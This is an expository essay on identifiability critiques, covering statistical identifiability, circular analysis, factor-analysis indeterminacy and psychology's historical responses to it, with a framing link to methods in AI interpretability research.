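# How research fields reorganised after identifiability and validity critiques, and what this suggests for AI interpretability

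## What is an identifiability critique, and what can a field do about one?

An identifiability critique is an argument that a field's evidence cannot single out the answer the field reports, because other answers fit that evidence just as well. It is one kind of validity critique, an argument that a method does not measure or show what its users say it does. Psychologists have faced an identifiability critique of factor analysis, a technique that explains scores on many tests by a few hidden traits. In 2009, critics accused brain imaging researchers of using the same data twice. In 2018, tests suggested that some saliency maps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, hardly depended on the classifier. Researchers now raise similar objections to AI interpretability, the attempt to work out what AI models have learned and how they produce their outputs.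 How a field can usefully respond depends on which of these objections it faces.

### The definition and a small example

Identifiability is a term from statistics. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the term's many uses in economics, begins by imagining that researchers have unlimited data of the kind they collect. A quantity is identifiable if those data, together with the researchers' assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it.

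In symbols, let θ stand for the unknown quantity (or list of quantities) and P(θ) for the probability distribution of the data that θ would produce. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, a guide for biologists who build mathematical models, give the standard condition. A model is identifiable when different values of θ always produce different distributions:

θ₁ ≠ θ₂ implies P(θ₁) ≠ P(θ₂)

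If two values produce the same distribution, no data from that experiment can favour one over the other. All the answers that fit the available evidence equally well form an equivalence class.

Suppose an instrument shows only the product of two unknown positive numbers, a and b, and it reads 6. The pair (2, 3) fits, and so do (1, 6) and (0.5, 12). If the instrument is exact, repeating the reading adds no information. If it is noisy, more readings might narrow the estimate of the product from 6 ± 0.5 to 6 ± 0.01. But the pairs that multiply to 6 lie along the curve b = 6/a, and extra readings make the band around that curve thinner without making it shorter, so a could still be any positive number after a million readings.

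Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, works through the same arithmetic for a quantity that decays at a rate set by the product of two parameters. Four pairs of parameters with the product 6 gave identical decay curves. Sampling the curve at more moments would not distinguish the pairs, because the analysis already assumes perfect knowledge of the whole curve.

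Real data can also fail simply because there are too few of them or they are too noisy. Preston and colleagues call this a failure of practical identifiability, and reserve the word "structural" for failures like that of a and b. According to *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), more informative data may overcome a practical failure, but a structural one requires measuring new variables or changing the model. An identifiability critique in the strict sense concerns structural failure, so a larger sample does not answer it.

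Whether something is identifiable depends on what the researcher is willing to assume. Lewbel argues that identification requires a model even in a pure experiment. In the example, if a and b must be whole numbers, the curve of possible values shrinks to four pairs: (1, 6), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1). If a must also be smaller than b, two remain. A claim that something is unidentifiable is therefore relative to a kind of evidence and a set of assumptions, and it is fair to ask whether the critic has left out an assumption that the field could defend.

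Identifiability can also apply to things other than numbers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) applies it to explanations of neural networks. It defines an explanation as identifiable if only one candidate meets fixed standards for validity. The algorithm that the network supposedly carries out takes the place of θ. For now this is partly an analogy, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) acknowledges, because interpretability researchers have not yet framed their questions as explicit statistical inference problems, in which P(θ) would have a definite meaning.

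### Three faults and what more data does for them

Non-identifiability is easy to confuse with circular analysis and with output that doesn't change when the thing it describes changes. All three can produce a convincing result that has no support, but they arise in different parts of an analysis.

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to select what to look at and then to test or measure it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, attribute the problem to noise. Every measurement mixes a true effect with chance, so a researcher who selects the strongest measurements will include some that are high partly by chance. Suppose 1,000 locations have no true effect, and each gives one reading of noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ten highest readings will average about 2.7, although every true value is 0. New readings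 from the same ten locations will average close to 0.

Collecting more measurements does not fix this. If each reading were the average of 100 measurements, the noise would shrink tenfold and the spurious average would fall to about 0.27, but the threshold for statistical significance would also shrink tenfold, so the ten locations would look just as significant as before. The researcher needs data that played no part in the selection. Circularity need not invalidate a conclusion, though. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, a published exchange among five specialists (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues), the statistician Thomas Nichols observes that the inflation of an effect's size shrinks toward zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise. Even when a researcher's circular analysis measures a quantity badly, the quantity may still be identifiable.

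Insensitive output is more like a kitchen scale whose needle has stuck at 6. It reads 6 for flour, for lead and for an empty pan. Taking more readings doesn't help, but a working scale could still identify the weight of the flour. The 2018 saliency tests gave reason to suspect this kind of problem. Méloux and colleagues recall that some maps still looked plausible after the testers had randomised the network's weights, the numbers set by training. That test is a null control, which means running the same analysis on a case known to contain nothing of interest. When a method fails a null control because its output doesn't depend on what it is analysing, researchers need another method.

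Passing a null control does not show that a quantity is identifiable. The instrument that shows the product of a and b would pass, since it reads 0 when both numbers are 0 and moves when either of them changes, but it cannot separate the two. Méloux and colleagues accordingly describe comparison with a randomised network as a very low bar, and they argue that non-identifiability underlies most of the failures reported in interpretability research. Even if they are right, it is still worth distinguishing circular analysis, stuck needles and unidentifiable quantities, because fresh data can fix only the first.

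### Possible responses

Suppose a field has been publishing values of a, and a critic points out that its instrument measures only the product. The field has roughly five options.

A field can add an identification assumption, which is a condition that singles out one answer. If the data determine only that the product of a and b is 6, fixing a at 1 makes b equal 6. Whether that assumption is harmless depends on what a is. Lewbel separates free normalisations, which change nothing of substance, from restrictions that have real content. If a only sets the unit of measurement, fixing it is as harmless as choosing metres over feet. If a is the strength of some actual process, then the 6 came from the assumption as much as from the data, and a colleague who preferred a = 2 would have reported 3. In Lewbel's example, a survey asks people whether they would pay a given price for a product. The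 scale there is money, so the analyst is not free to choose it. Softer assumptions carry the same risk less visibly. A Bayesian analyst can put a prior distribution on a and obtain a respectable-looking estimate, but Alsammani warns that, in any direction the data leave open, the result merely reflects the prior. Lewbel describes a sensible way to test such assumptions, which is to find the ones that yield a single answer, then drop the least defensible of them and see how far the answers spread.

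A field can add a new kind of evidence. A good measurement of a also determines b. Often the new evidence removes one ambiguity but leaves another. Alsammani analyses an epidemic model with five unknown rates. Hospital admissions alone determine only three combinations of these rates. Adding counts of new infections narrows four of the rates to two candidate sets of values, and an incubation period taken from clinical studies shows which set is right. The fifth rate, at which patients leave hospital, remains undetermined without counts of occupied beds.

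A more modest course is to claim only what all the fitting answers share. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008), a dictionary entry for economists, defines a function of the unknowns as identifiable if every answer that fits equally well gives it the same value. Here that function is the product of *a* and *b*. Reporting only the product also helps the field accumulate results, because two teams that fix *a* differently will publish conflicting values of *b* but agree about the product. Sometimes the shared content is a range. In an example of Lewbel's, the share of household budgets spent on food does not determine the share spent on clothing, but the clothing share can be no larger than whatever is left after food. A field that takes this course has to state its estimand, the exact quantity it claims to estimate, and that quantity may not be what anyone wanted to know.

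Replacing the method is more drastic, and easy to do in name only. New software for the same product readings will produce the same curve, however sophisticated it is. A real replacement requires different evidence or a different question. Méloux and colleagues discuss changing the question in interpretability. Researchers could require only that an explanation help them predict or manipulate the network, not that it be the only one.

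Finally, the field can carry on unchanged, which is sometimes reasonable. If every later use of a and b depends only on their product, then (1, 6) and (2, 3) work equally well, and the critique, though correct, has no practical effect. But Preston and colleagues caution that parameters which did not matter where researchers fitted a model can become critical where they use it to predict. If the next problem depends on a + b, the two pairs give different predictions, 7 and 5.

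### Evidence that a field has reorganised

The most direct evidence that a field has reorganised is a change in the share of papers that commit the criticised error or apply the remedy, counted the same way before and after. Changed rules at journals and funders are another sign. After psychology's replication crisis, when many published findings failed to recur, reformers promoted preregistration, in which researchers file their analysis plan in advance, and registered reports, in which a journal judges the plan before the results exist. Méloux and colleagues present both as examples for interpretability to follow. A field may also change its questions, for instance by asking about the product instead of *a*, or its infrastructure, meaning its shared software, data archives and standard tests.

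Rules and infrastructure are easier to document than habits, and they can exist for a long time without much effect. Mathematical biology is one example. Alsammani's tutorial traces structural identifiability analysis back more than five decades, and reports that a free software package analysed each of six small models in under 0.2 seconds on a laptop. Yet it also reports that modellers still underuse the analysis and apply it inconsistently, with infectious disease modelling as the documented example. In economics, Lewbel found in 2018 that theorists had built an active literature on reporting a set of possible answers instead of a single one, but applied economists seldom used it, perhaps mainly because the estimation methods were so complicated. A count of what ordinary papers do therefore deserves more weight than a new guideline or tool.

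A field can change after a critique without the critique being the cause. Cheaper computing or larger data sets can alter a field's habits at about the same time, and the critique may have come from dissatisfaction that was already changing them. The case that the critique caused the change is stronger if the trend shifted after the critique and not before, if neighbouring fields that did not face the critique changed less, or if the people who rewrote the rules cited it as their reason.

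### The interpretability methods in question

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple operations. Its weights stay the same for every input, while its activations are the numbers that a particular input produces along the way. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of these internal parts and computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods alongside older ones.

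A saliency map marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output. For an image classifier, one common version calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output, and displays the result as a picture.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, they might record the activations for thousands of words and train a simple classifier to use those activations to predict whether each word is a noun or a verb.

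Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned list. Researchers call these items features, and try to interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour. Some look for the smallest subset that reproduces the behaviour on a chosen set of inputs.

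Activation patching replaces part of the internal activity in one run of a network with activity from another run. A researcher might run a language model on one sentence about France and another about Italy, copy the activity at one location from the second run into the first, and check whether the model now names Rome instead of Paris.

Causal abstraction is the claim that the variables of a simple algorithm match particular parts of a network. To test it, researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change inside the network, and compare the two outputs. The usual score is the fraction of these paired changes that produce matching outputs.

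## What exactly can factor analysis not determine?

Factor analysis is a useful first case because its ambiguities have exact formulas, and the smallest examples need only a calculator. Test scores can fail to determine how much of each test's variance is unique to that test, which factors underlie the tests, and how much of a factor each person has. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

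### The common factor model

In *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, Steiger (1994) explains the idea behind the model using imagined records of five years of house fires in Canada. Fires that drew more fire trucks also did more damage, but the trucks did not cause the damage. Larger fires bring more trucks and destroy more property, so among fires of the same size the correlation would disappear. A common factor would explain the correlations between test scores in the same way, but nobody has measured the factor.

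The model treats each test score as a weighted sum of factors plus a remainder:

xⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + λⱼₘfₘ + eⱼ

Here xⱼ is a person's score on test j, and the f's are that person's values on m common factors. The λ's, called loadings, are fixed weights that show how strongly the test depends on each factor. The test's unique part, eⱼ, combines random error with whatever that test alone measures. Analysts usually scale the scores and the factors to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The unique parts must be uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, so that all the correlation between tests comes from the factors.

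If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A test's unique variance, the part of its variance that the factor does not explain, is 1 minus the square of its loading.

Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, gives an example with four tests whose loadings on a single factor are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, which is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the first two and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the last two. Four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so the model can fail. For instance, r₁₂ × r₃₄ must equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, and here both products are 0.096. If real correlations broke this equality by more than sampling error, no single factor could explain them. Steiger reports that the early factor analysts found this almost magical,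 because they could test whether an unseen cause might account for a set of scores.

Charles Spearman began this work in 1904, looking for a single general intelligence. Louis Thurstone extended the method to several abilities. The loadings would show which abilities each test drew on, and the factor scores (each person's values of f) would rate people on those abilities.

### Unique variances

Suppose two tests measure one factor and correlate 0.48. That correlation is the product of their loadings, λ₁λ₂, so it doesn't determine either loading on its own. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 fit, but so do 0.96 and 0.5. The first pair implies that 36% of the variance in test 1 is unique to it, while the second implies only 8%. Giving the same two tests to more people would not determine the loadings.

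A third test would. If it correlates 0.40 with test 1 and 0.30 with test 2, then

λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃ = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64

The other two loadings cancel, leaving λ₁ = 0.8 and a unique variance of 0.36. The sign of the whole factor is set by convention. If the third test did not depend on the factor, the calculation would become 0 divided by 0. This is why a one-factor model needs at least three non-zero loadings, as *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) notes.

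Two factors with four tests also fail, though this is harder to see. Four tests have six correlations between them. Two factors require eight loadings, and even after fixing one of these by convention, to deal with the rotation problem described below, the researcher has seven unknowns and six equations. For p tests and m factors, the equations outnumber the unknowns when

(p − m)² > p + m

With four tests and two factors, the left side of the inequality is 4 and the right side is 6. With five tests and two factors, they are 9 and 7. Steiger's rule is that the unique variances are almost certainly identifiable when the inequality holds. With three tests and one factor, both sides are 4, and the calculation above still works.

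The word "almost" matters when a factor affects only a few tests. Six tests with two factors pass easily, at 16 to 8. But suppose the factors are uncorrelated, and one of them affects only two tests, neither of which depends on the other factor. The data then determine only the product of its two loadings, and the original ambiguity returns. In 1956 the statisticians T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin found a condition that rules out such cases, which *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) restates. If any one test is removed, the rest must still contain two separate groups, each with enough independent loadings to tell all the factors apart. According to *When it counts* (2023), this requires at least three non-zero loadings on every factor and five on every pair of factors, however the researcher rotates the factors.

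Anderson and Rubin's condition guarantees identifiability, but some models that violate it may still be identifiable. Steiger wrote in 1994 that nobody had established necessary and sufficient conditions for identifiability, and that the literature contained several incorrect theorems. But a researcher can usually avoid the problem by including enough tests for each factor.

### Rotation

The next example has four tests, two verbal and two spatial. In the first solution below, each pair depends on its own factor. The unique variances of all four tests are held at 0.36 so that they don't affect the argument.

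| Test | Verbal factor | Spatial factor | Factor G | Factor H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| Map reading | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Paper folding | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

The columns for G and H come from plotting each test as a point, with its two loadings as coordinates, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees. This changes the points' coordinates but not their positions.

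With uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For vocabulary and reading, the original solution gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.64, and the turned solution gives 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. For vocabulary and map reading, the original gives 0, and the turned solution gives 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. The two solutions also agree for every other pair.

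A psychologist would interpret the first solution as two separate abilities, verbal and spatial, and the second as a general ability, G, that helps equally with all four tests, plus a leaning, H, towards spatial or verbal tasks. Someone one standard deviation above average in verbal ability and one below in spatial ability would, under the second interpretation, have exactly average general ability and a strong verbal leaning. The same correlations are therefore consistent with both Spearman's general intelligence and a pair of distinct abilities.

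Any other angle gives the same correlations as 45 degrees. Turning the axes by 30 degrees, for example, gives loadings of 0.693 and 0.4, apart from signs, and the correlations are still 0.64 and 0. If Λ is the table of loadings and T is any rotation, then (ΛT)(ΛT)′ = ΛTT′Λ′ = ΛΛ′, where the prime swaps rows and columns. The correlations depend only on ΛΛ′, so T does not change them.

More tests helped with the unique variances, but they do not fix the position of the axes. A researcher could give a hundred verbal tests and a hundred spatial ones and still turn the axes by any angle. To choose one position, the researcher has to add an assumption, such as Thurstone's simple structure, a preference for solutions with many loadings near zero. In this example, it would select the verbal and spatial factors. If the factors may correlate, even more solutions are possible. According to Peeters (2026),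 in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, fixing the solution requires at least m² − m restrictions for m factors, which is 2 for two factors and 20 for five.

Some conclusions hold under every rotation. In both solutions above, two factors are enough, and they explain 64% of the variance in each test. A psychologist who reported only these results would claim no more than the data support, but would have to give up naming the abilities.

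### Factor scores

With only one factor, a researcher can reverse the factor's sign but cannot otherwise rotate it. Even if the researcher knew every loading and unique variance exactly, the factor scores would still not be determined.

Take four tests, each with a loading of 0.6. Every pair correlates 0.36, and every unique variance is 0.64. The best linear prediction of a person's factor score is

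f̂ = 0.288(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

Let R² be the share of the factor's variance that this prediction captures. For one factor, a formula in Peeters reduces to

R² = S / (1 + S), where S is the sum of λ² / (1 − λ²) over the tests

Each test contributes 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625, so S = 2.25 and R² = 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

f̂ cannot itself be the common factor. Its variance is 0.69, whereas the model requires 1, and rescaling it would not help. Because f̂ is a multiple of the total score, removing from each test the part that f̂ predicts leaves four remainders that add up to zero for every person. The remainders therefore cannot all be uncorrelated (each pair correlates −1/3), but the model requires the unique parts of the tests to be uncorrelated. Johnson proves more generally that no weighted sum of the tests can serve as a common factor.

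A valid factor therefore needs something extra. It has the form f̂ + u, where u has a variance of 1 − R², here 0.31, and is uncorrelated with every test. The model asks nothing else of u. A random number generator could supply it. Let s be any variable with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 that is unrelated to the tests, and define

f′ = f̂ + 0.555s

This variable has a variance of 1 and correlates 0.6 with each test. Subtracting 0.6f′ from each score leaves unique parts that are uncorrelated with f′ and with one another. It satisfies the model completely, and so does its mirror image:

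f″ = f̂ − 0.555s

The two versions share f̂ and have opposite extra parts, so their correlation is R² − (1 − R²), or 2R² − 1, which is about 0.38 in this example. No two valid versions can have a lower correlation. Peeters credits the measure to Louis Guttman, who used it in 1955 to describe how far apart two equally valid versions of a factor can be.

A person whose test scores give f̂ = 0.5 and whose value of s is 1.5 scores 1.33 on f′ and −0.33 on f″. If the factor is normally distributed, the same test scores therefore place this person above about 91% of the population on f′ but only about 37% on f″. Johnson adds that u could have a highly skewed distribution, in which case the factor would seem to reveal a small group of exceptionally able people who do not appear in another valid version.

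The problem can be mild or severe, depending on the number of tests and the size of their loadings:

| Loadings of the tests on one factor | R² | Lowest correlation between two valid versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.38 | −0.23 |
| 0.577, 0.577 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four of 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Twenty of 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The R² values for the three-test factor and for the pair of 0.8 loadings match worked examples in the Personality Project's *Factor Score Indeterminacy estimates*, which documents a function in a widely available statistics package. *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* (Ward, 1986) gives the case in the second row, where two tests correlate 1/3 and two valid versions of their common factor can be uncorrelated. With the weak loadings in the top row, two versions can differ so much that people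 who score high on one tend to score low on the other. The pair of 0.8 loadings is the verbal factor from the rotation example, so even a psychologist who had settled on that rotation could construct two "verbal abilities" that correlate only 0.56.

Ward recommends at least six to eight items for a scale built by factor analysis, and preferably more. With loadings of 0.6, two sets of scores that fit the same factor equally well could correlate as weakly as 0.54 with six items, or 0.64 with eight.

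Steiger emphasises that this indeterminacy is not sampling error. The calculations treat the correlations as exact, as if everyone in the population had taken the tests. Each additional person adds four observed scores but five unknowns (one factor score and four unique parts), so a larger sample does not remove the indeterminacy. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, describes the infinitely many sets of scores that fit a given model as mathematically exchangeable.

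### Many factors, or one that nobody can observe?

McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, thought that Guttman had measured the wrong thing. McDonald argued that a factor has a unique definition, even though nobody can observe it or determine its values. On this view there is little point in asking how far f′ differs from f″, since at most one of them is the factor. McDonald wanted to return to earlier writers' measures, and saw nothing disturbing in them. For the four tests with loadings of 0.6, the correlation between the factor and its best prediction, R, is 0.83, which seems much better than the 0.38 given by Guttman's measure.

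Both figures come from the same R², so further calculation cannot decide between them. The disagreement is about what "factor" refers to. If people have some ability that exists independently of the tests, as the size of a fire does of the number of trucks, then McDonald is right that there is one factor and the researcher is only uncertain about it. *Factor Analysis* (2004), an encyclopedia entry, defends the model on similar grounds, arguing that a weighted sum of test scores changes its meaning whenever the set of tests changes, whereas a common factor can correspond to something that exists independently of the tests.

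But the equations do not include the assumption that such an ability exists. The prediction plus a random number satisfies them just as well. Even if one candidate is the real ability, researchers cannot tell which from the loadings. Peeters concludes that the loadings do not strictly determine what a factor means. McDonald's reply defends the idea of a single true factor but gives researchers no way to find it.

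Peeters discusses a related proposal by the statistician David Bartholomew, who argued in the 1980s that researchers should treat each factor score as a random quantity and report its probability distribution. With normal distributions, the person whose predicted score was 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 1.6. Peeters agrees that researchers should assess this uncertainty, but denies that this resolves the indeterminacy, because the most probable scores, f̂, still do not satisfy the model. For someone who only wants to rank people, the practical warning is much the same on either view, because an interval that wide covers most of the population.

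### Adding tests from an infinite domain

Another reply is that adding tests reduces the indeterminacy, as the last row of the table shows. Each new test with a loading of 0.6 adds 0.5625 to S, which pushes R² towards 1 and leaves less room for u. It takes 34 such tests to raise the lowest correlation between two versions of the factor above 0.9. Mulaik (1981), in *A Note on Sufficient Conditions that a Common Factor will be Determinate*, proved that a factor becomes fully determinate with unlimited tests, under conditions that keep the factors distinct from one another. Peeters proves a similar result and shows that, under the theorem's conditions, no finite number of tests removes the indeterminacy completely. Peeters therefore thinks the model may suit data with hundreds or thousands of variables better than it suits traditional psychological surveys.

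The proofs assume that the new tests measure the same factor as the old ones. This assumption matters because, as Mulaik and McDonald (1978) had themselves shown in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy*, different infinite sets of additional tests can determine different factors for the same original tests.

This can happen with the four tests that have loadings of 0.6. Suppose one team adds tests that each equal 0.6f′ plus a new unique part, and another team does the same with f″. Every new test correlates 0.36 with each of the original four, so both enlarged batteries fit a one-factor model perfectly. With enough tests, the first team will determine f′ and the second will determine f″, two factors that correlate 0.38. If the teams then gave all their tests to the same people, one team's new tests would correlate only about 0.14 with the other's. The teams would know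 that they had found different factors, but not which one the original tests had measured.

Steiger considers the appeal to an infinite domain circular, because the domain consists of tests that measure the factor, and the factor is whatever those tests have in common. Its defenders assume that unobserved tests will fit the factors of the tests they already have, and they do not explain how to define the domain without that assumption. Steiger expects real additions to a battery to change its factors almost every time. Mulaik had also suggested adding tests over a series of studies to check whether the earlier factors held up. Steiger answers that a successful series determines the factor only as well as the latest battery does, and that after a failure the researcher can always say the new tests came from the wrong domain.

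McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, accepts that a test developer has to justify the assumption that a domain exists and describe it clearly enough for someone to write further items. McDonald concedes that nobody can directly verify that the supply of items is infinite. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies can have only nine questions, though Haydn's 104 symphonies might provide enough to treat the supply as infinite. McDonald also suspects that people write their best items first, so later ones may belong less clearly to the domain or form separate groups.

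The charge of circularity is much weaker where such a description is available. A researcher can define the domain of sums of two three-digit numbers without looking at any correlations, and then test whether a single factor fits a sample of them. But this changes the estimand to a property that a specified set of items has in common, which need not be the hidden cause that Spearman was looking for. McDonald thinks investigators generally treat factors this way anyway. The description is also much harder to write for general intelligence than for addition, because people who disagree about what intelligence is will disagree about which tests belong.

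## How did psychology respond to the indeterminacy of factors?

Psychologists heard about factor indeterminacy almost as soon as Spearman had finished the theory it threatened. Spearman's *The Abilities of Man* (1927) explained scores on every mental test by one general factor, g, and one factor specific to that test. When Spearman discussed the book at a Harvard dinner, one of the guests, Edwin Bidwell Wilson, had just discovered that the general factor might not be unique. Wilson tried to explain this, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow the argument.

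Wilson was not easily deterred. *Edwin Bidwell Wilson* (Hunsaker and Mac Lane, 1973) describes him as a mathematician and statistician with a caustic tongue who, as a young student in Paris, published a vigorous attack on a paper by David Hilbert. In 1928 Wilson reviewed Spearman's book in *Science* and wrote a longer mathematical paper. Wellcome Collection's *Correspondence*, a file from Spearman's papers, contains letters between the two men from 1927 to 1933. Several statisticians joined the argument in print, and Spearman published two papers on the uniqueness of g, in 1933 and 1934.

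According to Steiger's *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s Some Interesting Parallels* (1979), psychologists somehow lost or forgot the early discussion of indeterminacy while popularising multiple factor analysis, Thurstone's version with several factors. In the 1970s they had much the same argument again. Steiger complained in 1994 that textbooks by writers committed to the factor model generally left out at least one of its three indeterminacies, or described it in misleading clichés.

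The historians Pat and Sandy Lovie went back to the letters in 1995 and read the dispute differently from Steiger. Whoever is right, six years of letters and two published papers show that Spearman did not simply ignore the objection, so psychologists forgot it later. Wilson's choice of journals may have contributed, since Hunsaker and Mac Lane mention that he preferred the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to the specialised journals that statisticians read. But he also answered Spearman in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* in 1929, where psychologists could easily have found the argument.

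Factor indeterminacy stayed forgotten for a long time. In *Better late than never*, the psychologist Moritz Heene recalls copying a journal article for a doctoral thesis in 2005 and finding, a few pages later, a discussion of the problem, which Heene had never heard of.

### Choosing the axes

Thurstone responded to the rotation problem by looking for simple structure, in which many loadings are near zero. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published Varimax, which became the most popular way to find simple structure by computer. It calculates the variance of the squared loadings for each factor and chooses the rotation that gives these variances the highest sum.

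In the earlier example of two verbal and two spatial tests, the squared loadings are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0 on the verbal factor and the reverse on the spatial factor. The variances of the squared loadings on the two factors add up to 0.205. Turning the axes by 30 degrees lowers this total to 0.051. At 45 degrees, where the factors are a general ability and a leaning towards one kind of task, every squared loading is 0.32 and the total is 0. Varimax therefore chooses the verbal and spatial factors, which give the highest total.

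Computers could do this for any set of tests, and Steiger writes that they turned factor analysis from the craft of a gifted few into something that virtually anyone could use or misuse. Steiger suspects that, along the way, people lost sight of the question of why they should expect simple structure at all. Varimax gives an answer whether or not that expectation is right. If people had a general ability and a leaning, the correlations among the four tests would be the same, and Varimax would still produce a verbal and a spatial factor.

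### When Varimax finds the real factors

For decades, textbooks said that every rotation fits equally well, yet recommended rotation because it makes factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, found that both claims could be true because the proof of equal fit assumes that the factors are normally distributed.

Means, variances and correlations completely describe normally distributed data, so nothing else in the data could reveal the axes. Data with other distributions contain more information. Rohe and Zeng rely on a theorem that James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860: the joint distribution of independent variables stays the same under every rotation only if the variables are normally distributed.

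Two independent factors could each be zero for 90% of people and, for the other 10%, equally likely to be above or below zero by a fixed amount. On a plot of the two factors, most people are at the centre and nearly all the others lie on one of the axes, so the points form a cross. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the cross look like an X. The two plots look clearly different, although the correlation is zero in both.

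Kurtosis measures the difference. It is the average fourth power of a variable's deviations from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A normal variable has a kurtosis of 3, and each factor in the example has a kurtosis of 10. At 45 degrees, each new axis mixes the two factors equally, and the kurtosis drops to 6.5. A researcher looking for the rotation with the largest fourth powers would therefore find the original factors. Varimax does this when applied to suitably scaled component scores. If the factors had been normal, the kurtosis would have been 3 at every angle.

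Rohe and Zeng prove that principal component analysis followed by Varimax recovers the factors, apart from their signs, if the factors are independent and have a kurtosis above 3. This result assumes unlimited data, but they extend it to large, noisy data sets under further conditions. They also show that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time must have a kurtosis above 3. Thurstone had advised researchers to look for many near-zero values and for "radial streaks" in their plots. Researchers who followed this advice were unknowingly checking an assumption that makes the rotation identifiable.

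Rohe and Zeng's main example records which of 102,660 words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the principal components show streaks at various angles, and Varimax lines them up with the axes.

The same idea underlies independent component analysis, which researchers use to separate mixed signals. Suppose two microphones record two people talking at once, so that each recording is a different weighted sum of the two voices. Mixing independent signals tends to bring their distribution closer to normal, just as it lowered the kurtosis from 10 to 6.5. The analysis therefore searches for the combinations of the recordings that are least normal. This can recover the voices, though not their order, sign or original volume, provided that no more than one of them is normally distributed. When the mixture is not a weighted sum, these assumptions are not enough to recover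 the voices, a problem that later arose in research on disentangled representations.

Rohe and Zeng's theorem is less useful for intelligence testing. Mental abilities tend to correlate, which is what Spearman set out to explain, and test developers often scale scores to follow a bell curve. In the four-test example, only half of each factor's loadings are zero, well below five-sixths, and four loadings are too few to judge a distribution. Even a correct rotation does not determine the factor scores of people who take only a few tests. The scores of an article described by 100,000 words are much more likely to be well determined.

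### Thomson's bonds

Godfrey Thomson, a professor of education, questioned whether the correlations required a general factor. Thomson's argument began with dice experiments in 1916 and grew into a model of the mind as a large collection of small elements, which Thomson called bonds. In this model, each test draws on a random sample of bonds.

Say there are N independent bonds, all equally important, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the bonds that the test uses. If two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the bonds, they will share about Np₁p₂ of them. The correlation between the tests is the number they share divided by the geometric mean of the numbers they use:

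r₁₂ = Np₁p₂ / √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √(p₁p₂)

Four tests that use 64%, 36%, 25% and 16% of the bonds would therefore have expected correlations of 0.48 between the first two and 0.20 between the last two. A single factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 produces exactly the same correlations for all six pairs. The tests pass Spearman's check for a general factor, although the model contains only thousands of unrelated bonds. Another version had just 12 bonds and implied 1,078,110 correlations, all of which Thomson reported had been calculated, without a computer.

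Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of Gs* that Thomson had only restated Spearman's theory. Chance alone does not produce the pattern, because the modeller must first choose the fraction of bonds each test uses, and that fraction is the square of a factor loading. Bonds that can help with any test also look a lot like general ability cut into small pieces. Cyril Burt had made a similar point in 1940, comparing the two theories to a bushel of wheat and the grains in it.

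Tredoux is right about the fractions, but the equivalence also counts against anyone who treats the correlations as evidence of a single mental capacity. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found that the two models can't be distinguished statistically, even though they describe how the brain works in radically different ways. Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016), in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, add that biological evidence cannot yet decide between them either. They also note that Thomson considered g one possible explanation among several, not a mistake, and wrote in an obituary of Spearman that there probably was a general factor.

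Thomson's model may have had so little effect because it made the equivalence class larger without offering researchers a new procedure to follow. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) observes that intelligence researchers largely ignore sampling theories like Thomson's, although such theories are hard to dismiss.

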